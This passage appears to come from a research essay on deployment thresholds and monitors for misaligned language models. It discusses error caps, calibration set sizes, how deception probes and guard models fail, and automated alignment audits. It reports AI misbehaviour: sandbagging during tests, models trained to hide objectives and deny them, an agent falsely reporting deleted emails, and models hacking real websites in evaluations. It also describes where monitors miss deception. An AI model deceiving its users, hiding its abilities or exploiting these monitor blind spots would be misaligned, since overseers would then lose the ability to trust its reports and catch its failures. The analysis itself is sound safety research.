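A developer that chooses a cap therefore makes an unstated judgement about costs. That judgement also depends on the prior, so two developers with the same cap and detector may disagree widely about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. With the original detector, a 1% cap implies a cost ratio of about 14 if half of all candidates are misaligned, and about 1,400 if only 1% are.

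A fixed cap also makes poor use of a better detector. Suppose the developer thinks a miss is 270 times as bad as a false alarm. If it switches to the better detector and keeps the 1% cap, only the false alarm rate improves, falling from 63% to 4.7%. The expected-cost rule would lower both error rates, cutting misses to about 0.4% and false alarms to about 9%.

The economist Aleksey Tetenov raises two more general objections in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014). The first is that keeping one error under a limit takes absolute priority over reducing the other, whereas most theories of decision-making weigh them against each other. The second is that only the frequency of the capped error counts, not its size. A cap on misses therefore treats a model that would do moderate damage the same as one that would cause a catastrophe.

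Tetenov calculates how much worse the capped error would have to be than the other error to justify conventional caps under a minimax rule. In some problems, it would have to be 19 times as bad for a 5% cap and 99 times as bad for a 1% cap. These figures rise to 102 and 970 if the loss grows with the size of the mistake. Tetenov considers even the lower figures rather large for many choices between treatments. For misaligned models they may be too small, so a developer should not adopt 5% or 1% just because they are familiar.

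Capping the miss rate is also harder to justify when there are few releases. Neyman and Pearson justified their tests as rules of behaviour that keep a person from being wrong too often "in the long run of experience", but a developer that releases a few models a year has no long run over which to average out a catastrophe. For a single release, the more relevant number is the probability that a model is misaligned given that it passed the detector. With the original detector and a 1% cap, that probability is about 0.14% if the prior probability of misalignment is 5%, but 2.6% if the prior is 50%.

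One advantage of a cap is that a developer can choose it without agreeing on a prior or assigning a cost to a catastrophe. As Feng and colleagues point out, weighing costs does not by itself keep either error rate below a stated level. Unlike a cost ratio, a cap can be checked by experiment, because an outsider with labelled examples can measure whether a detector misses more than 1% of them. A developer can also announce a cap before training finishes, which makes it harder to relax the standard when an expensive model fails.

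These advantages mostly help a developer state and enforce its threshold, and are less useful for deciding where the threshold should be. A sensible compromise is to choose the threshold by weighing costs over a plausible range of priors, publish the resulting miss rate as a cap, and recalculate the cap whenever the detector improves. Statisticians have begun to connect the two methods formally. *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification* (Li, 2020) presents an algorithm that links cost weights to control of the capped error.

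### Setting the threshold from a limited number of examples

The calculations so far assume that the developer knows the two bell curves. A real developer has only a *calibration set*, labelled examples that it kept out of the detector's training. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, provide a way to enforce a cap with such a set, whatever the shape of the curves. For a cap on misses, it works like this:

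1. Set aside half of the labelled misaligned examples as the calibration set, and train the detector on the other half together with the aligned examples.
2. Compute the detector score of each of the $n$ calibration examples, and rank the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank $k$, calculate the chance that a threshold just below the $k$-th lowest score has a true miss rate above the cap $\alpha$.
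4. Choose the highest rank for which this chance is no more than a small tolerance $\delta$, such as 5%.

The calculation in step 3 needs only the binomial distribution, which also describes repeated coin tosses. Consider the lowest-scoring 1% of all misaligned models, if the cap is 1%. Each calibration example has a 1% chance of belonging to this group. If at least $k$ of them do, the $k$-th lowest score is inside the group, so a threshold just below it misses less than 1% of misaligned models. The threshold breaks the cap only if fewer than $k$ calibration examples belong to the group, and the chance of that is

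$$P(\text{miss rate} > \alpha) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

With 300 calibration examples and a 1% cap on the miss rate, a threshold just below the lowest score has a 4.9% chance of breaking the cap. A threshold just below the second-lowest score has a 20% chance. A developer that wants 95% confidence must therefore set the threshold just below the lowest score.

A smaller calibration set might not be enough for even the strictest threshold. The chance that a threshold below every calibration score breaks the cap is $(1-\alpha)^n$, and setting this to be at most $\delta$ gives the minimum sample:

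$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

At 95% confidence, the developer needs 59 misaligned examples for a 5% cap, 299 for a 1% cap and 2,995 for a 0.1% cap. The number needed is roughly three divided by the cap. Aligned examples do not count towards it, although they can improve the detector and so reduce false alarms.

The minimum sample also causes more false alarms, because the lowest of 299 scores is usually well below the threshold that would give a miss rate of exactly 1%. The next table shows median results for the original detector with a 1% cap at 95% confidence. If the developer knew the curves exactly, the false alarm rate would be 63%.

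| Misaligned calibration examples | Misses allowed among them | Typical true miss rate | Typical false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.23% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.47% | 73% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 0.69% | 68% |

If the threshold is set so that the observed miss rate equals the cap, the true miss rate will often be above the cap, because the observed rate is only an estimate. With 300 examples and a 1% cap, this means accepting three misses in the calibration set, and the formula then gives a 65% chance that the true miss rate is above 1%.

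Tong and colleagues showed this in a simulation with the same two bell curves as the worked example. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each and chose a threshold for each one so that the observed rate of the capped error was at most 5%. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, did no better. Their own algorithm kept the true rate below the cap at least 95% of the time.

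The problem is worse when a developer trains the detector and sets the threshold on the same examples. Huang studied linear classifiers, which add up weighted measurements as a probe does, and found that they fell short of the target accuracy on average, not just half the time. The fitting procedure favours the weights that happen to perform best on that sample, so accuracy on the sample overstates accuracy on new data. Huang's correction estimates this bias by repeatedly splitting the data in half, then shifts the threshold to compensate. The developer therefore doesn't need a separate calibration set, which matters if misaligned examples are scarce.

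Huang also distinguishes between controlling an error on average and controlling it with high probability. Average control needs fewer examples. If the threshold is just below the lowest of $n$ calibration scores, the miss rate averages $1/(n+1)$ over all possible calibration sets, so 99 examples are enough for an average of 1%. But with 99 examples there is a 37% chance that the developer's threshold has a miss rate above 1%. Average control is therefore good enough for someone minimising expected cost, but not for a developer that has promised a regulator that its detector meets the cap.

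To be highly confident that the true miss rate is under the cap, the developer has to aim for an observed miss rate below it. This safety margin usually adds fewer false alarms as the calibration set grows. But Rigollet and Tong construct a case with two simple classifiers in which any combination that stays strictly below the cap has a much higher false alarm rate than the best combination the cap allows, and more data never closes the gap. They avoid the problem by replacing the yes-or-no count of errors with a smooth measure of how wrong each score is.

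### What the guarantee assumes

Tong and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the calibration examples and future cases are independent draws from the same population, which is a very strong assumption for misaligned models. The examples will mostly be *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned, while the models the developer worries about would have become misaligned by accident. Independence is also doubtful. If researchers made 299 model organisms using three recipes, scores may vary little within each recipe. In that case, the 299 examples provide about as much evidence as three independent ones.

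Even a modest difference between model organisms and real misaligned models can push the miss rate above the cap. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at −0.33 because model organisms score 2 on average, but real misaligned models average 1.5. The miss rate is then 3.4% instead of 1%. If they average 1, it is 9%. A larger calibration set of the same model organisms would only make the developer more confident in the incorrect 1% estimate.

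Simić saw a small version of this with a network that tests for normality. Simić calibrated it on 32,625 normal and 32,625 non-normal samples, and the 1% caps held almost exactly on fresh samples from the same sources. Simić then tried four other families of distributions that statisticians use to compare normality tests. The cap on non-normal samples passing as normal held in nearly every case but failed in one family for samples of 90 and 100 numbers, which Simić attributes to differences between that family and the training data.

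A developer can guarantee a cap on an error rate only if it has representative labelled examples of the responses on which that error can occur. Developers usually have such examples of honest responses, so they can cap a probe's false alarm rate. Labelled examples of strategic deception are scarce, so a stated cap on the miss rate in practice covers only the kinds of deception that researchers already know how to produce.

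Forecasters of political violence have the same difficulty with rare disasters. Tong and colleagues applied their method to data from the Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities. Of 6,365 observations, only 60 preceded the start of a state-led mass killing. With half of those 60 held out for calibration, even a perfect classifier could not achieve a cap below about 7% at 90% confidence. With their best classifier, users who wanted to keep false alarms to at most 40% would have to accept a cap of about 20% on missed killings. That is still useful for a warning system, but a comparable result for misaligned models would be a poor basis for deploying a model that could cause a catastrophe.

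### When the developer chooses whether to submit a model

So far we have assumed that the threshold doesn't affect which models are tested. But if an outside regulator runs the detector and developers choose which models to submit, a lenient threshold may encourage them to submit models they suspect are misaligned, in the hope that these pass by luck. The same could happen inside a company where product teams submit models to a safety team.

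*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this problem with drug approval. A trial costs a company $10 million, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million by running the trial, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million, so it does. If companies test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and an effective drug has an 80% chance of passing, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

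To remove the incentive, the regulator needs

$$\text{chance that a bad product passes} < \frac{\text{cost of submitting}}{\text{benefit of approval}}$$

For the $1 billion drug, this means a cap below 1%. Bates and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that if a company with an effective drug could choose its own terms of approval within this constraint, it would choose a likelihood-ratio test with the error capped at this ratio. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, a 2023 paper, reaches the same guideline for clinical trials and adds that a company's decision to pay for a trial is evidence that it thinks its drug works.

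Tetenov shows that a cap derived this way is also a minimax policy, because it keeps bad submitters out, so the regulator's worst expected result is zero. The earlier conclusion that minimax requires rejecting every model therefore doesn't apply here. A regulator with a prior would choose the same cap in the limit where nearly all potential submissions are bad. That assumption is plausible for policy proposals, since people can produce useless ones almost for free, but less so for frontier AI models.

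The right cap varies greatly with the stakes. In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) puts it at around 15% for an average late-stage drug trial, far looser than the FDA's 2.5%. Bates and colleagues find that current standards can be too loose for exceptionally profitable drugs. They assume the trials cost $50 million in total. If approval requires two successful trials, a placebo has a 0.0625% chance of passing, and testing one is unprofitable even if approval is worth $10 billion. If approval is worth $100 billion, a company would expect to make about $13 million from testing a placebo. Under the loosest standard they consider, which requires only one success in two trials, it would expect to make $444 million even if approval is worth $10 billion. They worry that Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat's much looser thresholds for severe diseases ignore this incentive to test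 ineffective drugs.

The same reasoning would imply a strict cap for a frontier model. If an evaluation costs the developer $10 million and permission to deploy is worth $10 billion, the cap has to be below 0.1%. That requires at least 2,995 misaligned calibration examples and, with the original detector, rejecting more than 86% of aligned models. Adding a non-refundable submission fee of $90 million would allow a cap just below 1% to deter the same developers. Money already spent on training does not count toward the cost of submission, just as it does not count toward the cost of a false alarm.

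A developer might also keep gathering evidence and stop at a favourable moment. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows how a regulator can remove the advantage of doing this. The regulator keeps a running evidence score that starts at 1 and is designed so that a bad product's expected score is at most 1, no matter when the developer stops. The chance that a bad product ever reaches a score of 100 is then at most 1%, so a regulator that requires 100 can let the developer choose when to stop and still cap the miss rate at 1%.

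*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies a regulator that weighs both kinds of error while anticipating who will submit, instead of only trying to keep bad products out. This is closer to the problem with AI, because developers may not know whether their own models are misaligned. A developer that wrongly believes its model is aligned will submit it under any cap that leaves a reasonable chance of approval. The ratio of submission cost to benefit leaves out the harm such a model could do. A regulator should therefore also calculate the cap that the harm from a miss would justify, and use the stricter of the two caps.

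## Error rates of detectors that read a model's internals

The calculations so far require the developer to know a detector's error rates or estimate them from labelled examples. Researchers have measured these rates mostly for probes, and mostly on single responses, as the share of deceptive responses a probe misses and the share of honest ones it flags. Judging a whole model requires combining a probe's scores on many responses, which creates further problems.

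### Training a probe and setting its threshold

Many later studies build on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute. A researcher who wants to do the same follows four steps:

1. Place a factual statement after an instruction to be honest, and the same statement after an instruction to be deceptive. Repeat this for many statements.
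2. Record the activations at one layer as the model processes each statement, and fit the weights so that the weighted sum is higher under the deceptive instruction.
3. Score a new response by computing the weighted sum at every token (a word or part of a word) and taking the average.
4. Score a large set of ordinary responses, presumably honest, and put the threshold where 1% of them exceed it.

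Each statement is worded the same under both instructions, so the probe has to detect something that the instruction changed inside the model. Step 4 uses no deceptive responses. It sets the threshold to cap the false alarm rate and does not control the miss rate.

According to Cooney and colleagues, the Apollo study reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. They could match this figure only by copying what looks like a mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold at the score that 1% of all tokens in the ordinary responses exceeded, without first averaging the scores within each response. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold using the averages, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses in a set of role-playing scenarios. Because the corrected threshold catches fewer deceptive responses, it must be higher than the original,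 so the original flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

The correction matters most for responses that pass the detector. If 5% of responses are deceptive, a response that passes has a 0.2% chance of being deceptive when the detection rate is 96%, and a 1.4% chance, nearly seven times as high, when the rate is 73.2%.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is calculated across all thresholds, so nobody could have used it to detect that the chosen threshold was wrong.

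### Why a high AUROC can hide a high miss rate

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on tasks closer to real work. They gave nine language models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps, under pressures such as broken tools or a notice from someone in authority. An automated judge then compared what each model told the user with the record of what it had done. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted queries and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the ones it was supposed to.

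A probe for false claims of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts from Gemini models. The table compares its detection rates at three false alarm rates with those for a pair of bell curves that have the same AUROC, like the curves in the worked example.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate, AgentDecept probe | Detection rate, bell curves with the same AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 71% |
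| 2% | 56.8% | 79% |
| 5% | 100% | 89% |

The AUROC can hide such a difference because it is the area under the whole ROC curve, and false alarm rates below 1% take up only 1% of the horizontal axis. Detection rates in that range can therefore change the AUROC by at most 0.01. A detector that caught nothing until its false alarm rate reached 2.1%, and everything after that, would also have an AUROC of 0.979.

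Neither detector in the table is better at every threshold. The bell curves are the better choice for a developer who can tolerate only 1% false alarms, but the AgentDecept probe is better if the main concern is misses, because it caught every false claim at a 5% false alarm rate.

That perfect score comes from only 37 transcripts with false claims, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 8% at 95% confidence. The 18.9% detection rate is 7 transcripts out of 37, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 35%. Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms per turn but detections per transcript. A transcript has 16 turns on average, and each turn is another chance for a false alarm, so the share of honest transcripts with at least one flag may be higher than the per-turn rate in the table.

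Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini's finished transcripts to an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied their probe to that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The probe can therefore detect whether GLM-4.7-Flash represents a transcript as false, but it has no access to anything Gemini represented internally and never wrote down. A developer can read its own model's activations directly, but these results don't show how much that would help.

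When Zhang and colleagues widened the target to include concealment and evasive wording, the detection rate stayed about the same at a 1% false alarm rate (17.9%) but was only 74.4% at a 5% false alarm rate.

### Failures missing from the training data

The worst misaligned behaviour may be of a kind missing from the detector's training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, simulated this with *guard models*, which are language models that label conversations as safe or unsafe. Because existing guard models may already have trained on every known type of failure, the researchers trained their own on a restricted set of conversations and tested them on seven types of failure left out of that set. The table gives detection rates for a guard model with 9 billion parameters, at a threshold that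 flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Type of failure | Guard model alone | With two anomaly detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
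| Lying about a failed or missing tool | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues report average detection rates of 38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% with the anomaly detectors, but these averages include the familiar failures. Over the seven unfamiliar types, the averages are 31% and 39%. A developer who had measured the guard model's miss rate on familiar failures would have expected it to miss about 9% of the unfamiliar ones, but it missed 69%. The calibration guarantee described earlier did not hold for these failures.

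An anomaly detector flags anything unlike the training data, whether or not it seems harmful. One of the two in the table measures how improbable a conversation's wording is under a model trained on safe conversations. The other measures how far a conversation's activations in the guard model are from those of a typical safe conversation, allowing for the directions in which safe conversations normally vary. Adding anomaly detection to a small guard model helped at least as much as making the guard model 20 times larger. Combining five guard models did not help, because they tended to give the same scores.

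Adding the anomaly detectors also increased false alarms. When Feng, Srivastava and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but the guard model with both anomaly detectors flagged 98%. The activation-distance detector caused most of these false alarms. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili examples to its training data, that detector and the guard model together flagged 7.6%, with no change in their detection rate.

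Training a guard model on more varied data clearly helped it catch scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference for most of the other unfamiliar types. In each test, the model was trained on six of the seven types and tested on the seventh.

A probe's detection rate can vary widely with the type of lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained a probe on fabricated answers and tested it on Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues that collects lies told for different reasons. At a single threshold, the probe caught 99% of lies in a game where the model had to convince the user of something false about itself. It caught 10% of lies in which the model denied knowing the user's gender, and none of those in which the model denied knowing how to do something hazardous.

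On the hazardous questions the AUROC was 0.13, far below the 0.5 of random guessing, so the probe usually gave honest responses the more suspicious scores. A new probe trained on half of those examples reached 0.95 on the other half, which shows that the activations did contain the information needed to identify honest responses. Using features from a sparse autoencoder did not consistently improve the results. Moustafa and colleagues did not report false alarm rates, and the 99% may be partly due to a cut-off that also flagged many honest responses.

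All of these tests used failures that researchers had collected or prompted. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 model organisms to hold a hidden belief or aim, reason about it privately, and deny it when asked. One believed the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest responses that pass, so guessing gives 0.5. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85 on models that a prompt had told to lie, and 0.52 on the model organisms. If its false alarm rate was 1% in both cases, it caught about 71% of lies in the first case and about 5% in the second. At 5% detection, a pass is almost no evidence of honesty, because if 5% of all responses are deceptive, 4.8% of those that pass are too.

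The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still scored lies higher than honest answers more often than not. Part of the problem was that Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold on ordinary responses, and it was wrong for these models. Their own probe, which reads the activations at the model's yes or no answer to "did you lie?", did somewhat better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65.

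A language model that read the organisms' private reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favours that model because Cooney and colleagues kept only responses in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several, but are far from supporting a claim such as 95% confidence that a model does not have a particular goal.

### What a probe learns to detect

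A probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, and that may only coincide with deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models play characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes seemed to work well when the true answers came from the normal assistant and the false ones from the character, but a probe can pass that test just by detecting which character the model is playing. When both answers followed the same character instruction, the AUROC of an Apollo probe for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

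Another of their tests checked whether probes could distinguish lying from disobedience. They told the model to put its answer in square brackets, then compared a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the exception tended to give reversed results elsewhere. Most of these probes had been trained on data in which lying coincided with breaking a rule, and they had apparently learned to detect the rule-breaking.

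Jayabahu shows that a flaw of this kind can be impossible to detect from honest responses. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same. If a probe is trained only on ally conversations, its labels are therefore identical whether the trainer wants it to detect the truth or the prescribed answer, and no one can tell from the data which one it has learned.

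When a model lies to a rival, the true answer and the answer it gives are opposites, so it matters which one a probe tracks. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. On those lies, a truth probe trained only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006, which is almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The first result alone might have suggested that the model had stopped representing the truth, but the second probe could still read it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, however. The prompt also states the secret outright, so the experiment provides little evidence about truths that a model has to work out for itself.

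A developer cannot fix such a probe simply by reversing its scores, because not every probe trained this way ranks responses backwards. In one comparison, two probes had perfect accuracy on new ally conversations, but on the same set of rival conversations one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. The developer would have needed labelled deceptive responses to know which of the two to trust.

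### Why misses are harder to measure than false alarms

Labelled examples of deceptive responses are hard to get because calling a response deceptive is a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues describe three ways the label can be wrong.

Behaviour that looks deceptive is sometimes a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell the difference, a researcher has to change the situation, particularly what the other party believes, and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

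The model may also be role-playing. In one widely used honesty test, it plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as though writing a story. An author who writes a lie for a character is not deceiving the reader, so it is unclear whether a perfect deception detector should flag this response.

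A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen through most attempts to persuade it otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, the claim was an honest mistake, but a test based on its usual beliefs would count it as a lie.

Wrong labels can distort the measured miss rate in either direction. Suppose a detector catches 99% of strategic deception and rightly ignores role-play, but a fifth of the "deceptive" test examples are role-play. Its measured miss rate will be about 21%, although its true miss rate is 1%. If all the "deceptive" examples were role-play, a detector that responds only to role-play would appear to miss almost nothing, and the developer would learn nothing about its miss rate on strategic deception.

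Labels on honest responses are usually less doubtful than labels on lies, so the measured false alarm rate is less affected by this problem. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the labels in one part of Liars' Bench, where models answer questions about dangerous subjects. The checker's judgment differed from the label for 13% of the responses labeled honest and 34% of those labeled as lies.

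Developers also discover false alarms during use, because someone investigates a flag and finds nothing wrong. A developer whose detector flagged nearly every Swahili conversation would soon notice, and could largely fix the problem with 20 examples. A miss can go unnoticed until it does damage, because nobody investigates a response that the detector passes.

Researchers can try to get better labels in several ways, each of which Smith and colleagues think is useful but incomplete. One is to look for any statement the model believes is false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes and answer similar questions about reflexes and role-play.

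Another labeling method relies on the model's written reasoning, where the model can plainly state an intention to deceive. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intention. A detector that only picked up written intentions would therefore score perfectly against these labels but fail on a model that had learned not to write its intentions down.

Training model organisms does not remove the difficulty either, because researchers must check that the model holds the belief they tried to give it. Training it to hide the belief removes some of the evidence for that check. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They also point out that researchers can prove a model organism is lying only if they have some method that exposes the lie,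 so tests include only lies that somebody could detect in at least one setting.

Zhang and colleagues studied agents at work, which gives firmer evidence because an agent's actions can contradict its reports. They label a report deceptive if it materially misleads the user, regardless of intent. This makes their labels more reliable, but some of the labelled behaviour may be careless or habitual overclaiming, and a detector that catches it might still miss a planned deception.

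### The case for optimism

Detectors trained on simple lies may still work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues do not argue that this will fail, and they note that machine learning has often benefited from this kind of generalisation. Several of the failures above look like fixable problems with the training data. Jayabahu recovered the missing information from the same kind of activations after training on the right examples, as did Moustafa and colleagues.

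von Klinski and colleagues went further and built a better probe without using any of their character data. They trained it on simple statements about cities, Spanish translations and chemical symbols, and added questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer, so that obedience and truth pulled in opposite directions. On the characters that reject basic facts, it reached an AUROC of 0.976 with Llama 3.3 70B, and it stayed at 0.9 or above for all three models they tested. They still expect that other misleading patterns remain to be found. And an AUROC of 0.976 leaves the detection rate at 1% false alarms almost entirely open, as the AgentDecept probe showed.

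*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from falsehoods that no experimenter planted. It studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly and so appear to contain the correct information. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements detected the false answers about as well as the model did when asked to judge its own answers. The model's judgements came close to those of an uncensored model.

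Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, and all four did better on more capable models. The lies were ones that a prompt had requested, and the researchers do not know whether the result also holds for lies that arise in training. They also did not test models that had been trained to evade the detectors.

Smith and colleagues respond to the optimistic view by arguing that a working detector is of limited use until somebody can show that it works. A developer is unlikely to hold back an expensive model, or a regulator to approve one, because of a detector whose miss rate nobody can test. A developer that weighs likely losses can still give the optimistic view some credit, but less than one might expect. Suppose it thinks the Apollo probe is equally likely to catch 73% of the deception that matters or only 5%. The probe's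 average miss rate is then 61%. If 5% of responses are deceptive, a response that passes the probe has a 3.1% chance of being deceptive, compared with 1.4% if the developer could be sure that the probe catches 73%.

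## From flagged responses to a verdict on a whole model

A developer deploys or rejects a whole model, but a probe scores one response at a time. To judge the model, the developer has to collect many responses, count how many the probe flags, and set the threshold on that count. Rejecting a model for a single flag would rule out almost every model. If the probe has a 1% false alarm rate per response, the chance that an aligned model gets through 1,000 responses without a flag is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000.

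### Counting flags

An aligned model averages 10 flags in 1,000 responses at this rate. Suppose a misaligned model is deceptive in 5.5% of its responses and the probe catches 73% of those, as the Apollo probe did on role-playing scenarios. That model averages about 50 flags. The standard deviation is about 3 flags for the aligned model and 7 for the misaligned one, so the two distributions hardly overlap.

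The expected-cost rule works on a count as it does on any other score. The likelihood ratio for $k$ flags in 1,000 responses is

$$\left(\frac{0.05}{0.01}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^{1000-k}$$

The likelihood ratio is about 1 at 25 flagged responses, and each further one multiplies it by 5.2. With a prior of 5% and a cost ratio of 1,000, the developer should flag any model with 23 or more flagged responses. This threshold flags about one aligned model in 3,700 and misses one misaligned model in 210,000. The expected cost per candidate is about 0.0005, compared with 0.87 for the original detector in the worked example. At a cost ratio of 100, the threshold would be 24, so people who disagree about costs would choose nearly the same threshold.

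Those numbers are far better than we should expect in practice. They depend on the probe flagging responses from every aligned model at the same 1% rate, and on misaligned models misbehaving often enough for it to show in 1,000 responses.

### Aligned models with different flag rates

If the probe flagged an aligned model on 2% of its responses instead of 1%, that model would fail the 23-flag test 28% of the time. At 3%, it would fail 92% of the time. Collecting more responses doesn't help, because a larger sample only measures the flag rate more precisely, and that rate also depends on habits unrelated to misalignment. With 10,000 responses, the threshold would be close to 250 flags, and an aligned model with a 3% flag rate would nearly always exceed it.

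Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe an example of this problem from the UK AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five models, some of which were *sandbagging* (hiding their abilities during tests), and a second team tried to work out which. The first team taught one of the benign models to overuse double negatives and repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, expecting these habits to set off deception probes, which they did. The second team could see what was causing the high scores but had no clean way to correct for it.

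A developer can try to adjust for such habits by measuring each model's score on harmless conversations and counting only the increase above that baseline. Taylor and colleagues tried this with a small set of conversations that the models had not written. Another benign model looked suspicious against that baseline, but no longer did when they later used a larger, more varied set.

### Misbehaviour too rare to sample

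Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in 10,000. If the developer tests it on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, there is about a 90% chance that it won't misbehave on any of them. If it misbehaves once and the probe catches it, the developer sees about 11 flags instead of 10.

The developer would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of including at least one bad one, and about 300 of the responses would be false alarms. To detect the problem from the number of flags alone, at three standard deviations above normal, the developer would need about nine million responses. It would also have to know the model's normal flag rate to within 0.01 percentage points.

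Serious misbehaviour can be even rarer than this. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the report Anthropic published in August 2026, says that the company's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs. In three incidents among these runs, the models hacked real websites, which Anthropic noticed only in a later review. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have missed all three about 98% of the time. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

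Once a developer has the right context, a rare failure can be easy to reproduce. When Anthropic edited the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Such contexts are hard to find before release, which is a reason to search for them instead of sampling at random.

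### How a whole-model audit works

A *whole-model audit* is a search of this kind that ends in a verdict on the model. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes alignment audits as systematic investigations into whether models are pursuing hidden objectives. To practise, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had teams of researchers investigate the model without telling them what the objective was.

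Language models now do much of this work. One model, the auditor, invents a scenario, plays the user, and follows up on anything odd. Another model then scores each transcript for signs of misalignment. The auditor can concentrate on situations where misbehaviour would matter most, such as work on the developer's own safety systems.

Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. A *coherently* misaligned model pursues the same bad goals across most situations, so an auditor has many chances to catch it, although it may be careful enough to hide. A model with *context-dependent* misalignment may behave well almost everywhere and badly in a few situations. Anthropic treats its audits as better evidence about the first kind, which it considers more severe. It relies more on monitoring and on trial use inside the company for the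 second.

The commentator thezvi doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous, because the triggering context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model could misbehave on one input in 10,000 during an audit and far more often after deployment.

### AuditBench: finding a behaviour that is known to be there

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of automated auditors so far. The researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. They planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers then trained them not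 to, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

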